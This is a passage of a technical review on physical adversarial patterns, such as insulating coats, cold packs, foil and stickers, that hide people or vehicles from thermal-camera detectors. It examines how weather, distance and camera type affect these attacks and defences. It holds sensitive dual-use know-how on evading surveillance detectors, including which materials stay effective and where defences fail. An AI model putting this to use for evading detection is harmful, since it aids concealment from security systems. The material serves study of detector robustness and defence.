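| 20 °C, sun (300 W/m² absorbed) | 41.5 °C | 46.6 °C | +5.1 |

An insulating pattern fades as the air approaches skin temperature. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* reports that above about 30 °C, the aerogel squares on its three-dimensional coat are nearly as warm as the body, and the pattern no longer shows clearly.

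In strong sun, the insulated areas can look warm because the insulation keeps absorbed heat from passing inwards. This happens only on the sunlit side, so one coat could show bright squares there and dark squares on the other side.

Wind brings every surface closer to air temperature. If it doubles h, the difference in the first row shrinks from 6.9 to 5.1 degrees. Rain cools cloth further as the water evaporates. It also coats foil with water, which has a high emissivity, so wet foil no longer reflects heat like a mirror. Dry foil looks cold under a clear sky but can look warm elsewhere. Foil at 28 °C with an emissivity of 0.1 would appear to be at 43 °C beside a sunlit wall at 45 °C.

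Cold packs behave differently because they hold their own temperature. Hu and colleagues used packs that stay at about 24 °C for up to ten hours. On a hot day, such a pack stands out more because the clothing around it warms up, but it also runs out sooner because both the body and the air heat it. In the 10 °C row above, where plain cloth is at 21.5 °C, a "cold" pack with an outer surface at 24 °C would look warmer than the cloth.

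The coat uses insulation, which has no cold source to run out, and its attack success rate (ASR) fell only slowly, from 83.17% to 77.83% across 3,600 images taken over five hours.

### When people fade without any pattern

Thermal crossover happens when a target and its background look equally warm. Gallagher and Oughton (2022), in *Assessing thermal imagery integration into object detection methods*, explain that it typically occurs twice a day, depending on the place and season. The ground warms past the target's temperature in the morning and cools below it later. A person's surface temperature varies less than a road's, so in a northern winter the two may never cross.

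The camera's position matters too. A camera on the ground often shows a person against a dark, cold horizon, while one on a drone shows them against the warm ground. Gallagher and Oughton therefore advise drone operators to check air and ground temperatures before flying with only a thermal camera.

*WiSARD* (2023), a collection of images for wilderness search and rescue, includes a coastal scene in which people are about as warm as the rocks they are on. A detector using thermal images missed all of them, while one using ordinary images found them with high confidence. This happens more often on rock and sand than on grass or soil because rock and sand store more heat.

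Simple temperature rules fail in the same conditions. *Addressing environmental and atmospheric challenges for capturing high-precision thermal infrared data*, a 2018 study of spotting people from drones, notes that the surroundings can exceed any fixed temperature threshold in the heat of the day. Its program instead combined a search for the hottest 1% of pixels with a test of local contrast. This method adapts to warmer weather, but it still can't find a person who is cooler than the ground.

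### Losses from February to July

The clearest figures on seasonal losses come from a camera above the harbour front in Aalborg, Denmark. Johansen and colleagues ran a competition in which entrants trained detectors on images from February, the coldest month, and tested them on other months. Their baseline was an ordinary YOLOv5. The scores below average mAP over ten overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%, so they are much lower than mAP50 would be. The weather averages come from Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues (2021), in *Seasons in Drift*, who published the original dataset:

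| Test month | Mean air temperature | Mean sunlight (W/m²) | Baseline mAP | Winner's mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | −0.5 °C | 24 | 30.7 | 41.4 |
| March | 3.8 °C | 99 | 28.5 | 37.3 |
| April | 4.5 °C | 67 | 20.4 | 34.1 |
| May | 10.7 °C | 257 | 15.6 | 30.3 |
| June | 16.4 °C | 256 | 15.4 | 29.3 |
| July | 12.9 °C | 270 | 14.4 | 25.7 |
| August | 16.9 °C | 198 | 19.4 | 31.1 |

Without any attack, the baseline's score fell by more than half between January and July, and even the winning entry's fell by 38%.

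Air temperature can't explain the whole pattern. July was cooler than June and August but had the lowest scores and the most sunlight. Sun-heated ground may therefore matter more than warm air, although seven monthly averages are weak evidence and the competition used an extended version of the dataset. September doesn't fit the pattern, since the winner scored 47.8 that month, better than in January. The number of people and vehicles in view also changes from month to month. About 97% of the labelled people are smaller than 32 by 32 pixels in area, so people close to a camera might be less affected.

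More training data from the same season helped only a little. When trained on a week of February images instead of a month, the baseline scored 29.6 in January and 10.4 in July. Johansen and colleagues conclude that variety in the training images matters much more than their number.

Nikolov and colleagues compared weather records with the performance of six models, including two detectors. Temperature and humidity had the most influence, followed by the change between day and night and how busy the scene was. Rain and wind had no visible effect, but average rainfall in the dataset was very low in every month except April, so heavy rain could still reduce performance. The images also show that people are brighter than the background in some seasons and darker in others.

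Retraining the six models on new images, collected whenever conditions had drifted, improved their later performance by an average of 25%. A defended detector would presumably need the same retraining, with new attacked images as well as clean ones.

### Do the attacks survive the weather?

An attacker can't rely on a pattern keeping its brightness, so it matters how much success depends on it. Hu and colleagues tested this for UPPA, their universal pattern of cold patches, by giving the digital patches six different grey levels:

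| Grey level | 0 (coldest) | 51 | 102 | 153 | 204 | 255 (warmest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 62.42% | 60.51% | 53.50% | 57.96% | 59.87% | 51.59% |

The coldest patches worked best and the warmest worst, but the rates in between don't fall steadily. The rates would be consistent with a test of 157 people, with 98 hidden at the coldest setting and 81 at the warmest. Hu and colleagues emphasise the advantage of cold patches, but for a defender it is more worrying that very warm ones still hid about half the people. If a change in weather turned the pattern from dark to bright, the attack's success rate might fall by only about ten percentage points.

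However, the test changed only the patches. The people and streets kept their original brightness, so the test doesn't show what happens when people are darker than the road. A patch can also fade almost completely in real weather. Chen and colleagues found that a patch close to the background's grey level hides far fewer people than a black one.

UPPA did worst on M3FD, the dataset with the most varied weather. Patterns optimised on M3FD hid an average of 52.59% of people across nine detectors. Hu and colleagues also took a pattern made for YOLOv3 on FLIR images and tested it on M3FD. Its success rate fell from 62.42% to 34.27%, which they link to the varied weather and recording conditions. But a pattern optimised on M3FD itself reached only 35.66%. The FLIR pattern did almost as well on M3FD as one made for it, so M3FD images are harder to attack with this method. The weather could be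 the reason, but the cameras and the size of the people also differ.

To prepare for changing conditions, the coat's designers photographed the same clothes by day and by night, both indoors and outdoors. The search program switched between these four appearances at random. It also varied the brightness of the insulating squares and the cloth, which made it more likely to select layouts that didn't depend on one exact contrast.

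The finished coat hid its wearer from YOLOv9 in 78.08% of images in sunshine, 75.83% under cloud and 74.58% in fog, with 1,200 images for each condition. Rates on a city road, a hillside and a riverside were between 75% and 78%. This is good evidence that ordinary changes in weather don't stop the attack, but the researchers don't report air temperatures and didn't test rain, snow or a very hot day. They also didn't make a coat without the four appearances for comparison, so the preparation may not be the reason for the steady results.

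### Do the defences?

The coat study also tested defences on rendered images that switched between the same four appearances. Without a defence, the ASR was 86.38%. Training on random dark patches lowered it by 9.18 points, the diffusion-based repair DIFFender by 10.27, and training on the coat's own patterns by 11.28. The best defence still left 75.10% of wearers undetected, even though the attack was not optimised again.

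These gains are far smaller than those Strack and colleagues measured for POD or Hu and colleagues measured for retraining against UPPA. Varied thermal appearance could be part of the reason, but only one training image in ten contained an attack, whereas Hu and colleagues trained mostly on attacked images. The share was kept low because larger ones cut AP on clean images by more than 10%. The coat's pattern also surrounds the whole body, which could be another reason. The results aren't broken down by day and night or by indoors and outdoors.

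KGAT, which gives more weight to training images where the detector gets the order of warmth wrong, depends more directly on temperature. The stability score that Zhao and colleagues give each pair of classes shows how. If the classes' average grey values follow bell curves with means μ₁ and μ₂ and spreads σ₁ and σ₂, the stability is

$$\phi = \left|\,1 - 2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right)\right|$$

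where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If people average 180 and the background 120, each with a spread of 30, the stability is 0.84. If warmer weather narrows the gap to 10 levels, it drops to 0.19.

Of the fifteen class pairs in M3FD, KGAT clearly helped only those where this score was high. Because weather can make an order unstable, the benefit probably shrinks where temperatures swing widely.

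The measure also ignores the sign of the difference, so a background averaging 60 levels brighter than people gets the same 0.84 as one 60 levels darker. For a training set recorded entirely in winter, it would indicate a very stable order of people and background, even though that order reverses in July.

A detector trained on such images can learn that people are warmer than the road, since this is true in nearly every example, and KGAT's weights reinforce this association. When asphalt reaches 50 °C and a person's surface is at 35 °C, a detector that has learned this is less likely to detect anyone in view, with or without a patch. KGAT doesn't require people to be the warmer class, though, so adding summer images would teach the detector that people can be either warmer or cooler than the road.

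Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that extreme air temperatures, or hot objects covering a large part of the scene, reduce KGAT's benefit. They suggest giving the detector the air temperature as an extra input. An easier step would be to invert the grey values of some whole training images, so that people appear dark on a bright street. POD inverts only small squares. Full inversion would only roughly imitate summer, because it would also darken a car's hot engine, which stays bright in any season.

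The ASR usually leaves out people the detector misses without an attack, so it can improve even as summer makes the detector worse. Suppose a defended detector finds 95 of 100 people in winter, and a pattern hides 40% of those, leaving 57 detected. In summer the detector finds only 50, and the pattern hides 30% of those, leaving 35. The ASR improves from 40% to 30%, but the detector now misses 65 people instead of 43.

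Zhao and colleagues, Hu and colleagues and the coat's designers all pool their defence results across temperatures. A direct test would be to train a defence on images from cold months, optimise new patterns against it and test them on images from hot months. The images already exist in *LTDv2* (2025), which contains more than a million thermal frames from nine months, with the temperature, humidity and sunlight recorded for each clip.

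## Does protection hold at longer range?

Security cameras at a fence or a harbour film most people from tens or hundreds of metres away, but nearly all physical tests of heat patterns take place within ten metres. Both the pattern and the person look smaller from farther away, so distance can make both the attack and the detector less effective.

### How many pixels a person fills

If a camera has N pixels across a horizontal view of angle θ, an object of height H at distance R fills about

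$$n = \frac{H}{R}\cdot\frac{N}{2\tan(\theta/2)}$$

pixels. Teledyne FLIR lists the camera behind its driving dataset as having 640 × 512 pixels, a 13-millimetre lens and a 45-degree view, which makes n about 773 times H/R:

| Distance | Person 1.7 m tall | Patch 20 cm across |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 263 pixels | 31 pixels |
| 11 m | 119 | 14 |
| 25 m | 53 | 6 |
| 50 m | 26 | 3 |
| 100 m | 13 | 1.5 |

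Strack et al. and Hu et al. kept only people taller than 120 pixels in their FLIR tests of POD and UPPA. Nearly everyone in those tests was therefore within about 11 metres of the camera, a distance that a car at 50 km/h covers in 0.8 seconds.

The number of pixels a person fills depends as much on the lens's focal length as on distance. A person who fills 120 pixels at 11 metres would fill the same number at 110 metres through a lens with ten times the focal length. Pixels on the target are therefore a better basis for comparing studies than distance, though few attack papers report them.

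### Attack results by distance

These are physical results for people, at the nearest and farthest distances tested:

| Attack | Nearest | Farthest |
|---|---|---|
| UPPA, cold patches | 100% at 4.8 m | 85.29% at 8.4 m |
| Insulating patch | 94.67% at 4 m | 77.25% at 6 m |
| *AdvDyn*, foil | 98.2% at 2 m | 90.1% at 8 m |
| Ellipse, cold patches | 100% at 2 m | 91.2% at 6 m |
| Triangle, cold patches | 45.8% at 2 m | 88.9% at 6 m |
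| Two lines, cold patches | 37.2% at 2 m | 66.7% at 6 m |

UPPA's attack success rate (ASR) was 100% up to 6.0 metres, about 97% at 6.6 and 7.2 metres, 87.10% at 7.8 metres and 85.29% at 8.4 metres. Each figure comes from only 23 to 37 images, and the last is consistent with the detector missing the pedestrian in 29 of 34. The decline is probably real, since the detector found nobody in the three nearest sets of images. Hu and colleagues attribute it to the pedestrian appearing smaller, which blurs the thermal contrast.

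But the pattern can't have blurred away completely at 8.4 metres. The test camera had a resolution of 384 × 288 pixels. If its view was also 45 degrees wide, a person at that distance was about 94 pixels tall, and each cell of UPPA's six-by-six grid was about four pixels wide.

The insulating patch lost 17 points when Wei and colleagues moved the camera back by two metres. They had fitted the patch to one view of one person, so it may have suited the original distance better. Blur seems an unlikely cause at such short range.

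Chen and colleagues provide the most useful distance results because they also tested the detector on people without patches. The detector found 98.7% of these people between 2 and 8 metres, so the patch must have caused most of the misses. They write that the attack remains consistent beyond 15 metres but give no success rate for that distance.

In *Adversarial Infrared Geometry*, by contrast, lines and triangles both hid more people at 6 metres than at 2, and lines did best at 5 metres, with 97.7%. The camera had only 160 × 120 pixels, so the detector may have had trouble finding people at longer range even without a pattern. The paper doesn't give detection rates for unpatterned people at each distance, so the shapes may have caused fewer of the missed detections than the table suggests.

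Zhu and colleagues tested their car stickers on rendered images at distances from one to eight metres. The ASR was above 80% at most distances but dipped at two metres, perhaps because of the mix of views in the detector's training images. Their results for real cars combine all distances. Even at eight metres, a 4.4-metre car seen from the side would be about 425 pixels wide in the FLIR camera's image, so these are all close-ups.

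There is even less data on how the defences perform at different distances. The tests of POD and of retraining against UPPA used stored images, and their results weren't broken down by distance. The physical trial of DIFFender, the repair method based on a diffusion model, included varied distances but combined the results into a single number.

### What happens to the pattern farther away

On a person 1.7 metres tall, each cell of UPPA's default pattern is about 7 centimetres wide. With the FLIR camera, a cell covers two pixels at 27 metres and one pixel at 55 metres. Somewhere between those distances the camera can no longer resolve the pattern, although the person is still 24 to 49 pixels tall and well worth detecting. The attack could plausibly work at 20 or 30 metres, but none of the success rates above was measured at that range.

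The lens is the first of three things that remove detail as distance grows. Even a perfect lens spreads a point of light into a spot about 2.44λF wide, where λ is the wavelength and F is the focal length divided by the width of the opening. For the FLIR camera, F is 1.0, so radiation at 10 micrometres makes a spot about 24 micrometres wide. The camera's pixels are about 17 micrometres wide, so the spot spreads into neighbouring pixels.

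Pixels also average whatever falls on them. Take the insulated coat from the previous section's example, on a 10 °C day in the shade, with plain cloth at 21.5 °C and insulated cloth at 14.6 °C. If insulating squares cover half the coat and are too small to resolve, the camera records their average:

$$\bar T = \tfrac12(21.5) + \tfrac12(14.6) \approx 18\ ^\circ\mathrm{C}$$

The torso is now 8 degrees warmer than the street instead of 11.5, but a coat with insulation all over would be only 4.6 degrees warmer. That coat should therefore hide its wearer better than the pattern at long range. The aerogel clothing showed the opposite at close range, so an attacker has to choose which distance to prepare for.

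Air weakens the contrast further. If it absorbs evenly along the path, it transmits a fraction τ = e^(−kR) over a range R, where k depends on the weather and the waveband. Air that transmits 80% of the radiation over one kilometre transmits 98% over 100 metres and 33% over five kilometres. The loss is the same for the target, the pattern and the ground beside them, so it dims the pattern without changing its shape. Turbulence over hot ground also blurs the image.

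Once a target is narrower than a pixel, its contrast with the background becomes roughly

$$\Delta T_{seen} \approx \tau\,q\,\Delta T$$

where q is the share of the pixel that the target fills. At one kilometre, each FLIR pixel covers 1.3 metres, and a person half a metre wide fills at most about 0.4 of it. With τ at 0.8, the 11.5-degree contrast shrinks to about 3.6 degrees, or 2.5 degrees if squares cover half the coat. A good sensor can still register either difference. The harder problem is that sun-warmed stones and bushes can differ from their surroundings by just as much, and the person no longer has a recognisable shape.

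Chen and colleagues note that at long range, coarse pixels turn fine stripes and grids into false, broader patterns, an effect called aliasing. This happens before the detail disappears completely, so a fine pattern could look quite different at 30 metres from what its designer intended.

### Vehicles at one to five kilometres

Military researchers have studied small thermal targets for much longer than they have studied adversarial patterns. DSIAC, the US Defense Systems Information Analysis Center, distributes a large collection of colour and mid-wave infrared images from the Army's night-vision laboratory. The images show people, civilian vehicles and foreign military vehicles at known distances. Drivers took the vehicles round a circle 100 metres across, one to five kilometres from the cameras, so that they could be recorded from all sides.

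In *Long-Range Thermal Target Detection in Data-Limited Settings Using Restricted Receptive Fields* (2023), Poster, Hu and Nasrabadi measured the targets in these images. The average target is 61 pixels wide and 24 tall at one kilometre, and 12 wide and 4 tall at five. A sticker a tenth as long as the vehicle would be about six pixels wide at one kilometre and one pixel wide at five. *A high performance approach to detecting small targets* (2020) uses the same collection under its older name, SENSIAC, and describes the vehicles at 3.5 to 5 kilometres as small bright spots that are hard to see.

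Detectors can score very well on these images if they train and test on the same videos. In *YOLOatr*, a modified YOLOv5 trained on four vehicles at 1.0 to 2.5 kilometres had an mAP50 of 99.6% at those distances. At 3.0 kilometres, which wasn't in its training data, it scored 37.7%. An ordinary YOLOv5 fell from 99.4% to 26.3%. At the longer distance, the modified detector did fairly well on the tank, at 62.2%, but poorly on the pickup truck, at 16.3%.

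The smaller size of the targets can't explain such a collapse. Poster and colleagues measured an average target width of 23 pixels at 2.5 kilometres and 19 at 3.0. The camera's view of the valley also changes between those distances, so the detector was tested against a new background as well as smaller vehicles.

Their own experiment supports this explanation. They trained detectors at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 kilometres and tested them at the distances in between. These are the mAP50 scores:

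| Detector | 1.5 km | 2.5 km | 3.5 km | 4.5 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, small version | 96.6 | 44.8 | 77.2 | 19.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, smaller version | 88.8 | 54.2 | 76.8 | 18.7 |

Both did much worse at 2.5 kilometres than at 3.5, although the vehicles appeared larger. The 3.5-kilometre images showed the same view of the valley as the training images from 3 and 4 kilometres, while the view at 2.5 kilometres was new. When Poster and colleagues copied a correctly detected vehicle to other parts of the same image, YOLOv5 missed most of the copies unless they included a large square of the original background (100 by 100 pixels).

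The cause may be the network's receptive field, the area of the image that can influence one prediction. It is 725 pixels wide in YOLOv5, but the largest vehicle at five kilometres fits in an 18-pixel square. The vehicles covered so few pixels that the network learned to rely on the surrounding valley. A network with a receptive field limited to 49 pixels found nearly all the copies.

Both detectors scored below 20 at 4.5 kilometres even against a view they knew, so familiar scenery doesn't explain everything. Targets also look so small at that range that slight errors in a box count heavily. If a target is 12 pixels by 4 and the predicted box is two pixels too low, the overlap is only a third, which is below the usual 50% limit, so the detection counts as wrong. Some of the lost score may therefore come from vehicles that an operator would still have noticed.

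Mahalanobis and McIntosh (2019), in *A comparison of target detection algorithms*, rate the difficulty of the DSIAC images by the number of pixels on the target and local contrast. Camouflage can lower the contrast everywhere, or match part of the vehicle so closely to the ground that fewer pixels stand out. When trained and tested at five kilometres, *YOLOatr* scored 99.5% at night and 88.3% by day. Contrast is usually greater at night, so a modest loss of contrast could affect even a detector trained for the range.

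These studies cover ordinary detection and report no tests of heat patterns or of defences against them. Wei and colleagues cite two attacks on infrared surveillance, one on ship detection and one on target detection, but both alter the pixels of a stored image. It is therefore unknown whether any of the defences designed for pedestrian detection would help with vehicles at these distances.

### What training at close range leaves out

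A detector trained on large patches learns that a person can have a sharp-edged dark or bright area on the chest. At 100 metres, the same patch only makes a few pixels slightly dimmer, and the close-up examples don't prepare the detector for that. POD's "patch" class can't help much either when the patch is 1.5 pixels wide. At that size, a predicted box that is half a pixel off in both directions has an intersection over union of only 29% with the true box.

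The 120-pixel filter could make distant people even harder to detect. Strack and colleagues applied it to the training images as well as the test images. If smaller people remained in the background without labels, the detector learned to ignore them. Anyone using the method to monitor a distant fence should restore those people and their labels to the training data.

Simply pasting smaller squares onto smaller people wouldn't be realistic either, because the squares would keep their sharp edges. A better way to make distant examples is to put the pattern on a large, detailed image of a person and then degrade the whole figure:

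$$x_{far} = \tau\, D_s\big(B(A(p,x))\big) + (1-\tau)\,b + \eta$$

Here A(p, x) is the person with the pattern, as before, and B applies the lens blur. D_s averages blocks of s by s pixels, b is the background's grey level and η is fresh sensor noise. The noise has to be added last because averaging removes most of the noise in the original picture. With s = 9, a 120-pixel person becomes 13 pixels tall, about the size of someone at 100 metres. The program can then place this figure in a suitable part of a real scene. The formula needs grey values that rise in proportion to the incoming radiation, so they must be taken before any automatic contrast adjustment.

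Tests need to vary the backgrounds as much as the heat patterns. The DSIAC results show that a detector can appear to work very well at long range because it has memorised one valley, and a defence tested there could appear effective for the same reason. Testing at a new site would show whether the results depend on that valley.

Detectors for small targets also need finer grids. The finest grid in a standard YOLOv5 has cells eight pixels tall, so a 13-pixel person is less than two cells tall. *YOLOatr* adds a finer detection layer for this reason. In the same study, an ordinary YOLOv5 did slightly better when trained from scratch than when started from a network trained on colour images. Starting with a robust colour network, which looks promising for close-range thermal detection, may therefore be less useful at longer range.

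Poster and colleagues expect image-repair software to recover very little detail from a thermal target 15 pixels wide. A longer lens would capture real detail, but it would also make the heat pattern visible again, so the detector would need the same protection at 100 metres as at ten.

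## Does protection carry over to other cameras and wavebands?

A thermal detector often runs on a different camera from the one that recorded its training images. The new camera may have a different resolution or waveband, or its software may adjust contrast differently, so the same coat or sticker can look quite different. Attack papers often report that a pattern transfers to other datasets, but this doesn't show that a defence would transfer too, and hardly anyone has tested whether one does.

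### What changes between cameras

Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, reviewed nine public collections of thermal drone images and found large differences in how the cameras formed, processed and stored the picture. Only five of the nine collections state the camera's waveband. These are the main differences between cameras and their likely effects:

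| Difference | Effect on a heat pattern | Effect on a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | A coarse sensor blurs small cells that a fine one shows sharply | The training patches have the wrong sharpness |
| Sensitivity | Very little, since a contrast of 4 degrees is 80 times what a 0.05-degree sensor can resolve | The image noise differs from the noise in training |
| Waveband | Foil and some coatings can change from dark to bright | The detector expects the wrong brightness for metal and sunlit surfaces |
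| Cooled or uncooled sensor | Uncooled sensors smear fast-moving patterns | Training on sharp patches leaves out smeared ones |
| Contrast processing | The same patch gets a different grey value | Methods that rely on the order of warmth can fail |
| Compression | Large uniform shapes survive | The detector finds fewer people to begin with |

Most long-wave cameras use uncooled microbolometers, whose pixels warm up when radiation hits them and take time to cool down, so moving objects leave a trail. A typical response time is 10 milliseconds. In that time, in the 45-degree view of the FLIR driving camera, a person walking past five metres away moves about two pixels, and a car passing at 50 km/h ten metres away moves about 11. A 20-centimetre sticker on the car is only 15 pixels wide, so its edges would blur. Mid-wave cameras typically have cooled sensors that respond faster, so a sticker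 that fails on a cheap camera could work on an expensive one.

Contrast processing varies even between cameras with similar sensors. Some simply stretch the grey scale from the coldest pixel to the warmest, but more use histogram equalisation, which gives more grey levels to the temperatures that fill most of the picture. Some surveillance cameras also sharpen edges and adjust contrast locally, so KGAT can't rely as much on the order of warmth. Lenhard and colleagues note that an owner who doesn't know which processing the camera applied generally can't reverse it.

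Compression harms ordinary detection more than it harms a coarse adversarial pattern. In *Lost in Compression* (Bhowmik et al., 2022), a detector trained on uncompressed FLIR images had an mAP of 0.823. On JPEG images it scored 0.789 at quality 50, 0.426 at quality 10 and 0.109 at quality 5. Retraining on quality 5 images raised the last score to 0.613, but the detector still lost much more accuracy on small objects than on medium-sized ones. JPEG discards fine detail first, so it can erase a distant person's outline while barely changing a uniform piece of insulation close to the camera. A defender should therefore compress the training images the way the camera does.

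### From long-wave to mid-wave

Radiation rises faster with temperature in the mid-wave band than in the long-wave band. For a small temperature difference ΔT, the relative change at wavelength λ is roughly

$$\frac{\Delta B}{B}\approx\frac{c_2}{\lambda T^2}\,\Delta T$$

where c₂ is 14,388 micrometre-kelvins. At 300 K, one degree changes the radiation by 4.0% at 4 micrometres and by 1.6% at 10.

This makes hot objects dominate a mid-wave image. If a scene's coldest point is at 5 °C, a person is at 30 °C and a car exhaust is at 85 °C, a camera that spreads the incoming radiation evenly over 256 grey levels gives the person a value of about 62 at 10 micrometres but only 29 at 4. One hot engine could therefore darken both the person and the pattern much more on a mid-wave camera than on a long-wave one.

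In daylight, mid-wave images contain a substantial amount of reflected sunlight, while long-wave images show mostly emitted heat. A foil patch that looks cold in a long-wave image because it reflects the cold sky could therefore reflect the sun and look bright in a mid-wave image. After dark, the same patch could look cold in both.

Some coatings have different emissivities in the long-wave and mid-wave bands. Thick, dull anodised aluminium has an emissivity of about 0.95 in the long-wave band but only about 0.65 in the mid-wave band, where its oxide layer is more transparent. It therefore reflects about 5% of the surrounding long-wave radiation and 35% of the mid-wave. *MEC-Patch* includes several kinds of anodised aluminium, but Huang and colleagues give each material a single emissivity, so their simulated patterns may not apply to mid-wave cameras. Chen and colleagues describe their emissivity-based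 attack as robust across environments and devices, but its contrast could also change with the waveband if its materials' emissivities do.

Insulation and cold packs should carry over better than foil because they change the surface's temperature. If the outer material emits well in both bands, it looks cold in both. This is a prediction, since no published attack seems to have filmed the same pattern with both kinds of camera.

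### Does an attack carry over?

The fullest test of attack transfer is for UPPA, the universal pattern of cold patches. Hu and colleagues trained nine detectors on FLIR version 1.3 and optimised one pattern for each detector on the same dataset. They then tried these patterns, unchanged, on four other datasets. They also optimised new patterns on each of those datasets, which gives a useful comparison. These are the attack success rates (ASR), in per cent:

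| Test images | YOLOv3, FLIR pattern | YOLOv3, new pattern | YOLOX, FLIR pattern | YOLOX, new pattern | Mean of nine, FLIR pattern | Mean of nine, new pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIR v1.3 (source) | 62.42 | – | 42.14 | – | 58.8 | – |
| FLIR v2 | 43.64 | 47.27 | 75.31 | 77.16 | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| LLVIP | 41.41 | 45.45 | 94.29 | 53.47 | 65.9 | 72.1 |
| MFNet | 77.01 | 86.21 | 83.97 | 87.02 | 75.2 | 77.9 |
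| M3FD | 34.27 | 35.66 | 73.15 | 77.85 | 46.3 | 52.6 |

Against YOLOv3, the pattern did 19 points worse on FLIR v2 than on its original dataset. A pattern optimised on FLIR v2 did only four points better there, so most of the drop must come from the images or how the detector handles them, rather than from poor transfer. Against YOLOX, the original pattern did better on all four new datasets than on the one it was optimised on.

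Averaged over the nine detectors and four new datasets, the FLIR patterns hid 61% of people, compared with 67% for the new patterns. An attacker therefore usually loses little by not having the defender's images. One exception was YOLOF on LLVIP, where the FLIR pattern hid 36.63% of people and a new one hid 97.14%.

The table can't show how much of each change comes from the camera, because the scenes, the people's sizes and the detectors' accuracy also change. All nine detectors had a clean AP between 88% and 93% on FLIR v1.3, but Hu and colleagues give no clean scores for the other datasets. They use FLIR v2 to represent a change of sensor without explaining how its camera differs from the one used for FLIR v1.3, and both datasets come from the same manufacturer.

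Lower accuracy can raise or lower the ASR. On unfamiliar images, a detector may find many people with a confidence only just above 0.5, so almost any disturbance would hide them. Or it may find only the clearest figures, who are harder to hide. Because the ASR leaves out people the detector misses even without an attack, it doesn't measure how many people in total would get past the new camera.

The physical trial of UPPA is better evidence about cameras. Hu and colleagues filmed the cold patches with a camera that had a different manufacturer and a lower resolution than the one used for the FLIR training images, and the pattern still hid people in over 90% of images. The attack therefore worked across the two cameras at close range, but both were probably long-wave, so the trial probably didn't test a change of waveband.

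### What undefended detectors lose on unfamiliar images

In September 2026, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, measured the loss for vehicle detectors on drones. They trained on three thermal datasets and tested on two others. On new images from the three training datasets, the detector had an mAP of 63.3, averaged over overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%. The table shows its scores on the two unseen datasets, before and after adding training images from them:

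| Added training images | Kust4K | VTUAV |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 25.6 |
| Colour photographs turned grey | 59.3 | 33.7 |
| Grey photographs and artificial thermal images | 62.4 | 40.2 |
| Real thermal images | 67.5 | 52.3 |

Without any attack, the score fell by 12.5 points on Kust4K and by 37.7 on VTUAV. All five datasets used long-wave sensors with 640 × 512 pixels, so a change of waveband or sensor resolution can't explain these drops. The drones that recorded VTUAV flew at 5 to 20 metres, much lower than those in the training data, so vehicles appear larger and from different angles.

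The grey photographs contain no information about heat, yet adding them gave about half the gain that real thermal images gave on Kust4K and 30% of it on VTUAV. Much of the loss therefore comes from unfamiliar scenes and viewpoints rather than from how heat appears in the images. A defender who moves a detector to a new site could start by adding ordinary photographs of that site to the training data. Eker and colleagues found that the extra images lowered the score on the original datasets by at most 0.4 points.

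They also inverted training images at random, because some thermal cameras show hot objects as white and others as black. Without this step, a detector trained on cold patches that appear dark could receive images where they appear bright after someone changes a camera setting.

Lenhard and colleagues compared YOLOv8 and YOLO11 in several sizes and found that the choice of training data mattered more than the version or size of the model. Their best set-up still missed over 40% of drones. Transfer between datasets also worked better in one direction than the other, so a detector that does well when trained on one dataset and tested on another may not do well when the two are swapped.

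### Does a defence carry over?

Zhao and colleagues tested KGAT on three datasets but trained a new detector on each. Their results show that the method can work with different training images, but not that a trained detector stays protected on a new camera. To test this, they would have to train a detector on FLIR ADAS, for example, and attack it on M3FD without further training.

The closest thing to a test of this is an experiment with POD, the method that trains on random squares. Strack and colleagues trained their detector on FLIR images and apparently used the same detector on CVC-14, where it still did far better against shape-optimised patches than a detector with standard training. This suggests that the benefit can carry over to another dataset. But the clean CVC-14 images were easy for both detectors, and the patches were probably not optimised against the POD detector.

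The retraining against UPPA has the opposite problem. The undefended YOLOv3 was trained only on FLIR images, while the retrained one was apparently also trained on images from MFNet, the dataset used in the test. Some of its improvement may come from training on MFNet images rather than on the adversarial patterns. Retraining on clean MFNet images alone would show how much, but Hu and colleagues don't report this control.

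No published study seems to have trained a thermal defence on one type of camera and tested it on another. For the drone dataset Hamburg2, two cameras, with 640 × 480 and 1024 × 768 pixels, filmed the same flights at the same time, so differences between the images come almost entirely from the cameras and their processing. A similar recording of people with and without heat patterns would allow a fair test of defences across cameras. The test would need scores on images without heat patterns, and newly optimised attacks, for both cameras.

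Until someone tests this, it is safest to assume that a defence needs retuning for each type of camera. For some methods, retuning should take little time or data. POD trains in under half an hour, and the infrared version of DIFFender learned its thermal style from ten images.

### Does a visible-light camera help?

Cold packs under a coat don't show in an ordinary photograph, so in daylight a visible-light camera can find a person whom the thermal detector misses. Attackers have responded with patterns that work in both wavebands. *CDUPatch* uses printed colours that warm up differently in the sun, and *MEC-Patch* combines materials with different colours and emissivities.

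Long and colleagues report combined success rates for *CDUPatch* of 57.5% to 74.6% across four datasets and four detectors. Huang and colleagues report 64.1% to 86.1% for *MEC-Patch* across three datasets and five detectors. The two combined rates for *CDUPatch* that can be checked, 71.5% and 65.2%, are averages of the visible and infrared rates, so a combined rate isn't necessarily the share of vehicles that both cameras miss.

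For an operator who gets an alert when either camera finds the vehicle, the important number is the share that both miss. If one camera misses a share a and the other a share b of the same vehicles, that share must satisfy

$$a+b-1\;\le\; P(\text{both miss})\;\le\;\min(a,b)$$

The published rates for each band give these limits:

| Attack and detector | Visible ASR | Infrared ASR | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
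| *CDUPatch*, YOLOv5 | 69.2% | 73.8% | 43.0–69.2% |
| *CDUPatch*, YOLOv8 | 63.0% | 67.4% | 30.4–63.0% |
| *MEC-Patch*, YOLOv5 | 64.2% | 76.8% | 41.0–64.2% |
| *MEC-Patch*, YOLOv11 | 61.0% | 78.4% | 39.4–61.0% |

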